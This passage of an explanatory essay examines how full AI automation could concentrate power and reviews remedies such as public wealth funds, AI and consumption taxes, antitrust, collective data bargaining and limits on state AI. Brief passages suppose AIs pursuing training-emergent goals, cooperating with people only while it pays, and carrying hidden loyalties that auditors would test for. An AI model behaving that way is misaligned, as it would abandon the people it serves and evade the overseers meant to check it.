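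Critch then changes the details. In one version engineers automate their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks keep up by automating as well. Some countries try strict rules, but businesses move to countries with looser ones. The ending is the same each time because competitors replace anyone who slows down. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever people or companies carry out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon rejoins them, so persuading everyone to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one.

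Critch's story depends on an alignment failure. The companies in it follow goals that emerged from training and that nobody fully understands. A company whose AI served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient as the others, but it would spend its profits on what the shareholders wanted, which presumably includes having enough oxygen to breathe.

Competition could do serious damage even if every AI were loyal to its owners. Suppose each of 100 companies can earn $1 million by draining a lake, which does $10 million of damage shared equally among all 100. Each company loses only $0.1 million from its own draining, so it goes ahead. When all 100 do it, each earns $1 million and loses $10 million. Governments can solve such problems together, as when most countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Loyal AIs might make such agreements easier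 to negotiate. But people who own no shares would have no AI negotiating for them unless their government provided one.

### Whether competition preserves human values

Millidge is more hopeful about competition in a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. He points out that plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When a species becomes common, others gain by evolving to exploit its weaknesses. He also argues that competition produced human kindness, because groups that cooperated did better than individuals who fought alone, and anger at cheats helped keep cooperation going. AIs competing with one another might develop similar values for the same reasons.

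He thinks this requires competitors to have roughly equal power, chances to gain from cooperating, good communication and a memory of how others behaved. He also thinks they must not always be able to calculate the best moment to cheat, so that simple rules such as "don't steal" remain useful.

Suppose two traders each earn $3 a day from honest dealing. If one cheated, he would earn $5 that day, but the other would stop trusting him and he would earn $1 a day afterwards. Over ten days, he would earn $30 by being honest and $14 by cheating. But if the other trader had nothing he wanted, he would lose nothing when she stopped trusting him. Likewise, an AI would lose nothing if people who couldn't help or hurt it stopped trusting it.

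Several replies to the talk raise this objection. One commenter sees no reason for coalitions of AIs to include people, and compares the AIs with companies, which can have reputations and make agreements although nobody would value a world that contained only companies. Another points to how people have treated other animals. A third argues that groups of AIs might cooperate so well that they looked like a single actor to outsiders, in which case several AIs would protect people little more than one would.

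Another commenter distinguishes caring about a friend from being friendly only for advantage. The second kind of friend will betray you when the advantage ends. Evolution gave people real affection partly because they couldn't easily drop it, but an AI might learn to behave cooperatively and stop as soon as conditions changed.

In a reply that appears to be his, Millidge mostly accepts these points. He claims only that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution, and he agrees that cooperation among AIs need not involve people. That falls well short of a reason to expect that people would be safe. In the talk he suggests connecting human brains directly to computers so that people could take part, but nobody knows whether that could make people useful enough to matter.

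### Whether rivalry between owners would protect everyone else

If AI stays under its owners' control, ordinary people face a similar problem with those owners. In the past, rulers competed partly for people. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia offered French Protestants land and tax exemptions, and about 20,000 came. He shared their faith, but he also wanted skilled workers for a country that had lost much of its population in war. A fully automated state would not need refugees as workers, and its rulers might see them as an expense.

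Competition could discourage states from supporting their citizens. Suppose two equal states can each grow by 30% a year if they reinvest everything, and one slows its growth to 27% by supporting its citizens. After 20 years, the other state's economy would be about 60% larger. If the two were close to war, the state supporting its citizens would be under strong pressure to stop.

This pressure should weaken as economies grow. The owners of a much larger economy could keep people comfortable with a tiny share of it, unless a rival was so close that even that share mattered. The American horse population recovered to several million because people enjoy riding, not because the economy needed horses, but their owners decide how many there are and how they live.

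Concern for their reputations can also lead rivals to treat people better. In 1952 the American government told the Supreme Court that racial segregation in schools helped Soviet propaganda and damaged the country's standing abroad. This concern depended on the United States wanting to win over foreign audiences, not on its needing Black workers or soldiers. If a few AI owners controlled every government worth winning over, this incentive would protect people only as far as those owners cared about them.

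Rivals inside a country might still compete for public support. In 1867 the British Conservatives gave many working men the vote, partly to outdo the Liberals. Two AI companies might similarly make promises to voters to win a government's favour, as long as votes still decided who governed. The companies could also agree to ignore voters.

Hanson suggests that property law could protect people because AIs would rely on it too. Robbing retired people would make other owners fear they might be next, which is one reason rich societies don't take pensioners' savings. The protection would be strongest where ordinary people and the most powerful owners held the same kinds of shares and used the same courts. But governments have sometimes protected property selectively. In the nineteenth century, the United States guarded settlers' titles to land while taking land from Native Americans, and the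 settlers had little reason to fear that they would be next.

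## Proposals for keeping power distributed

Many proposals for a fully automated economy would give more people a share of the machines, so that property law protects more of them. Others would tax the machines, keep AI suppliers competing, let people bargain collectively over their data, or limit who can give orders to a government's AI.

### Sharing ownership

Most people now depend on wages, and they have bargaining power because employers need their work. Shared ownership could replace the wages under full automation, but people living on dividends could not bargain by withholding work.

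#### Public wealth funds

In a public wealth fund, a government owns shares and spends the returns or pays them out. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the largest such plan for AI in the US Senate in June 2026. Companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would hand over half of their stock, and later half of any new shares they issued, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office, says a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. That is right if the fund is worth $7 trillion, since 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

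OpenAI's Sam Altman has a smaller plan in which six companies would each give the government 5% of their shares. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value these shares at about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year and their price rose by 10% a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over ten years and have no shares left. Hill and Menke would prefer a permanent fund that spends only its returns, like Norway's.

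#### What Alaska and Norway suggest

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The fund holds over $89 billion and paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. The first payment was also $1,000, but a dollar then bought about three times as much.

Politicians decide the size of Alaska's dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half to help balance the budget, and the state's Supreme Court later ruled that residents had no automatic right to the rest. His successor won the 2018 election after promising larger payments. Alaskans therefore protect the dividend mainly by voting, and owning the fund in common gives them little extra power.

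Norway's $2.2 trillion fund holds about $390,000 for each Norwegian, compared with about $20,000 for each American in Sanders's fund. But it invests only abroad and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so it is nearly always a small shareholder. In 2025 it voted against a plan to award Elon Musk Tesla shares worth up to $1 trillion, and the plan passed with more than 75% of the vote.

Both funds have supplied income for decades without giving citizens much control over companies. Sanders wants citizens to have control as well. A seven-member commission would use the public's votes to block decisions it thought would harm Americans. The president would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. But anyone who controlled four of the seven members could block decisions at every large AI company. Congress could reduce this danger by dividing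 the shares among fifty state funds with separately chosen trustees, or by letting citizens vote their own shares.

A government that owns shares in AI companies also regulates them. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, since a government might hesitate to lower the value of its own shares. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds. One difference is that the state owned the oil before anyone drilled for it, while AI companies already have shareholders, who would lose half their stake.

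#### Endowments and computing capacity

Under universal basic capital, individuals would own the shares themselves. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe shared ownership as a kind of insurance. If AI stalls, the shares are worth little but people still have wages. If AI replaces workers, the shares should rise as wages fall.

The United States has adopted a small version. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 8% a year, the money would grow to about $4,000 by the child's eighteenth birthday and then yield $320 a year. An income of $20,000 a year at a 5% return would require $400,000 per person, or $136 trillion for the whole country, which is most of what American households now own.

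A government can cut a dividend more easily than it can confiscate private accounts, but people can sell the assets in their accounts. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and by the late 1990s a few businessmen controlled much of the country's industry, partly through later, rigged auctions. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would leave holders with little more than an income.

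In 2024 Altman suggested giving everyone a share of an AI system's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or donate. This would replace labour more directly than a dividend, because people would again have something others wanted to buy. Holders would still depend on whoever ran the data centre, who could refuse to serve them, so they would be safer if several operators had to honour the same share.

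### Taxing AI and capital

A government that depends on wage taxes has a reason to care whether its people can work. Taxes on AI could replace the revenue, but they wouldn't give the government that reason.

#### From wages to consumption

Korinek and Lockwood calculate how much a wage tax could raise as the labour share falls. If the tax rate is too high, people work less, so there is a maximum:

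largest wage-tax revenue, as a share of output = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share, and ε (epsilon) is roughly the percentage by which people increase their work when they keep 1% more of their pay. With ε = 0.5, wage taxes can raise at most 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, but only 9.5% when it is 10%. American governments collect about 25% of GDP in tax. Wage taxes alone couldn't raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29%.

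The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, doubts that this will happen soon. Its *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) estimates that the labour share would have to fall from 57% to 52% in a single year for tax revenue to drop below the previous year's, and to about 21% for the tax base to keep weakening over a decade. ITIF considers a fall to 21% too extreme to plan for. Full automation is that extreme, so the estimate is more useful for the next few budgets than for the long run.

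Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax in the first stage of their analysis, when machines do the work but people still do the spending. The tax reaches owners who live on their wealth, and a constant rate doesn't discourage saving because people pay the same rate whenever they spend.

Suppose one person in ten owns everything and buys all $100 worth of consumer goods. A 100% tax on those goods doubles prices and raises $100, and the government pays each of the ten people $10. The nine others can buy $5 worth of goods each at pre-tax prices, and the owner can buy $55 worth. At a rate of 900%, the nine would get $9 worth each and the owner $19 worth. In the model, the rate can rise until consumption is almost equal. In practice, people would evade a very high tax or make more things at home, so Korinek and Lockwood allow a supporting role for taxes on capital.

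One proposal is to tax AI services only when households buy them, because taxing the AI that a bakery uses would discourage it from adopting a cheaper way to make bread. ITIF's main objection to token taxes, that they make firms pay simply for using AI, therefore doesn't apply to this version. The proposal would also tax rents, meaning returns above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile, such as income from unimproved land and monopoly profits. Rents are hard to distinguish from rewards for taking a risk.

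#### Harvesting from AI

Consumption taxes would raise little if the owners of AI already had all they wanted and reinvested nearly everything, or if AI systems controlled the capital and pursued their own goals. In those cases, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing AI capital directly. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year.

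If the capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax, a 4% tax leaves growth of about 15% and a 10% tax leaves 8%. People receive more under the higher tax for about the first fourteen years and less in every year after that. The best rate rises to about 11% if people value extra consumption much less as they grow richer.

The model assumes that a government can collect the tax, which is doubtful if the owners of AI also supply the government's police, soldiers and tax collectors.

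#### Capital that moves abroad

Korinek and Lockwood model a single economy, so capital in their model cannot move to a country with lower taxes. A data centre that earns a 10% return before tax would earn 7% after tax in a country that taxes profits at 30%, and 8.5% in one that taxes them at 15%. A company can move legal ownership of an AI model to another country more easily than it can move a building.

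More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American groups from two of its main rules. The worldwide tax on capital that Trammell and Patel think is necessary would be much harder to agree on.

Consumption taxes avoid most of this problem because they depend on where the customer lives. France and Britain similarly tax the local revenue of large digital companies, at 3% and 2%. Foreign governments can still object. Canada dropped its own such tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Governments could also tax land and power plants, which can't move.

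### Keeping suppliers in competition

Competition policy tries to preserve customers' ability to go elsewhere. Under guidelines from 2023, American agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares, so if two of four equal firms merged, the index would rise by 2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250, from 2,500 to 3,750.

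Merger control can stop large acquisitions. Nvidia gave up its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after regulators opposed it. But companies can also combine without a formal merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid it about $650 million, largely to license its models. The British regulator treated the deal as a merger but allowed it. Merger control also can't stop a company from outgrowing its rivals.

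#### Equal access

Narechania and Sitaraman propose requiring dominant suppliers to serve everyone on equal terms, as American law has required of railways since 1887. That duty would have barred Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf just because a competitor was about to buy it.

Suppliers sometimes have good reasons to refuse a customer, for example one they suspect of preparing cyberattacks, so a regulator would have to judge individual cases. A supplier could also technically obey the rule while giving its own products faster service. If Goldstein and Salib are right that AI isn't a natural monopoly, the market for models may not need such rules, though cloud computing might.

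The European Union has gone furthest. Its Digital Markets Act bars designated platforms from ranking their own products above competitors'. Its Data Act, which began to apply in 2025, requires cloud companies by January 2027 to stop charging customers for switching to another provider.

#### Open-weight models

An open-weight model gives customers an alternative that no supplier can take away. In the earlier example, a mediocre one cut the highest price that a logistics firm would pay for AI from $60 million to $16 million.

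Releasing a model's weights publicly is risky because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them, and users can often train away the model's safeguards. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, every person who downloaded it would add to the chance of a catastrophe. One compromise is to release weights only after defenders have had time to prepare. This works better against cyberattacks than biological threats, because software companies can often fix a flaw in weeks, while vaccines take longer. Delay also lets the supplier keep its market power until the release.

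Governments have placed few restrictions on open-weight models. In 2024 the US Commerce Department recommended monitoring the risks and not restricting releases for now. The EU's AI Act exempts all but the most capable open models from some duties.

### Bargaining together over data

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that writers, researchers and ordinary users bargain together over the information that trains AI. This would resemble a strike, which can often get workers better terms than quitting one at a time. Organisations that their members trust would hold the information and negotiate payment and permitted uses.

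Suppose an AI supplier would lose $100 million if it lost access to all 1,000 newspapers in a group, but only $10,000 if it lost access to any one of them, because the others report the same events. The newspapers could get at most $10 million in total by bargaining separately, but could ask for up to $100 million by bargaining together.

#### Why AI might reward larger pools of capital

Vincent and colleagues argue that information is hard to sell profitably in a competitive market because copying it costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. To charge for it, producers have relied partly on copyright and secrecy, and partly on how hard it is to find useful information among the rest.

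AI removes much of that difficulty. Suppose a published paper contains an idea that would lead to a better battery. A small firm with a clever chemist might once have noticed it first, but if every firm's AI notices it on the same day, the firm that can pay for a factory soonest will profit most. Investors would then gain by pooling their money and letting a few people or AI systems decide how to use it. Larger pools would earn more and attract more money. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme case, in which one or very few actors hold most of the capital, a "capital singularity".

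They conclude that publishing information freely can concentrate power, since those with the most capital can do the most with it. For the same reason, they doubt that open-weight models would be enough to keep power distributed.

The argument comes without supporting measurements, and its last step is the most doubtful. Once a fund is large enough to build a battery factory of efficient size, a hundred times as much money may not make that factory more profitable. The claim is stronger for training AI models, where fixed costs are very large.

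#### Antitrust and other obstacles

Antitrust law is the main obstacle, because competitors who agree on a price may be breaking it. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to create a safe harbour, a rule that would protect such groups from prosecution. They admit that collective action could also produce harmful cartels. High prices for data might even help the largest AI suppliers, which could afford them more easily than start-ups.

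Buyers can also refuse to make a deal. A 2021 Australian law lets news publishers bargain collectively with large platforms. Google and Meta signed deals with publishers, but Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals. When Canada passed a similar law, Meta blocked news on its Canadian services. An AI supplier that trains its models mainly on practice problems might find it even easier to refuse.

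Full automation would weaken this kind of bargaining further. If AI did all the research and writing, people could withhold little except information about their own lives and wishes.

### Limits on the state's AI

Soldiers and officials restrain rulers because they can refuse unlawful orders. Several proposals would give AI systems in state service a similar role. Governments could require these systems to obey the law over any leader, and require officials from separate institutions to approve the most dangerous orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend buying military AI from several suppliers. In the earlier plot example, one model controlled all fifty units, and the chance that they all obeyed was 95%. If five models controlled ten units each, and each model independently had a 95% chance of obeying, the chance that all fifty units obeyed would fall to 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

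A leader could still order engineers to retrain the models, so people outside the government need to know what instructions the models follow. Legislators could inspect those instructions, and auditors could test the models for hidden loyalties. Armed forces will object that disclosure helps their enemies, but a committee sworn to secrecy could do some of the checking.

Existing rules are weakest for government and military uses of AI, where the danger is greatest. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't cover the government's own AI. The EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses. American military policy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it is an internal directive that the Defense Department can rewrite.

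#### Data centres in several democracies

Some people also want democracies to share the data centres that run the most capable AI, so that no single government could control all of it. This would restore some of large countries' dependence on their allies. In 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in Europe.

The main weakness is that a host country controls only the building and its electricity. An American operator might still be able to switch off the models from abroad, and the American government could block new chips. More sites would also give spies more places to attack. Cost can lead companies to build outside democracies, where some of the cheapest land and power is. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, within a larger campus planned to reach five gigawatts.

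#### When oversight concentrates power

Stronger oversight of AI companies could concentrate power in the government. The US government has taken stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that the administration took these stakes without congressional approval. He compared the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Trump announced the government's stake in Intel days after calling for the company's chief executive to resign.

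Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that many of the deals use structures whose legal authority is untested, according to analysts. If a president could also decide which AI models companies may sell, he could use that power against companies that criticised him. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests this is plausible.

Weak oversight would leave the companies free to accumulate the same power. Dividing the authority among courts, legislatures and regulators would reduce both dangers, and so would the strong local governments that Myerson recommends. Dividing authority would also slow decisions, which could be harmful if AI developed quickly.

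### What governments and economists have proposed

By December 2026 no government appears to have created a fund that holds AI shares for its citizens, or a tax on AI tokens or computing. The fund in the Sanders bill, which is still only a proposal, would pay for housing and other public needs as well as dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans favoured making AI companies transfer half their stock to such a fund, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has also discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026). The Tax Foundation lists other American proposals, including Senator Mark Kelly's for a fund paid for by the AI industry and Sanders's for taxes on automation.

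Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 25 November that he agreed in principle with a fund like the one Sanders proposed and had asked two ministries to study it, according to Anews' *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens* (2026). Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* notes that his government has not said who would pay for it or who would qualify. The government already sets conditions for foreign AI investors. Google, for example, is to spend 600 million ringgit ($146 million) on water supplies and train 1,000 young Malaysians in AI.

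In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now" (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build institutions that "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society."

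The statement doesn't endorse any particular tax, fund or law. Lichtenberg (2026) notes that it doesn't claim to have answers, and that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Its breadth is probably why so many people who disagree about policy signed it.

AI that complements people would keep firms dependent on workers, making many of the other remedies less urgent. But Korinek (one of the statement's organisers) and Lockwood report that steering technology towards helping workers stops being effective once labour has lost most of its value.
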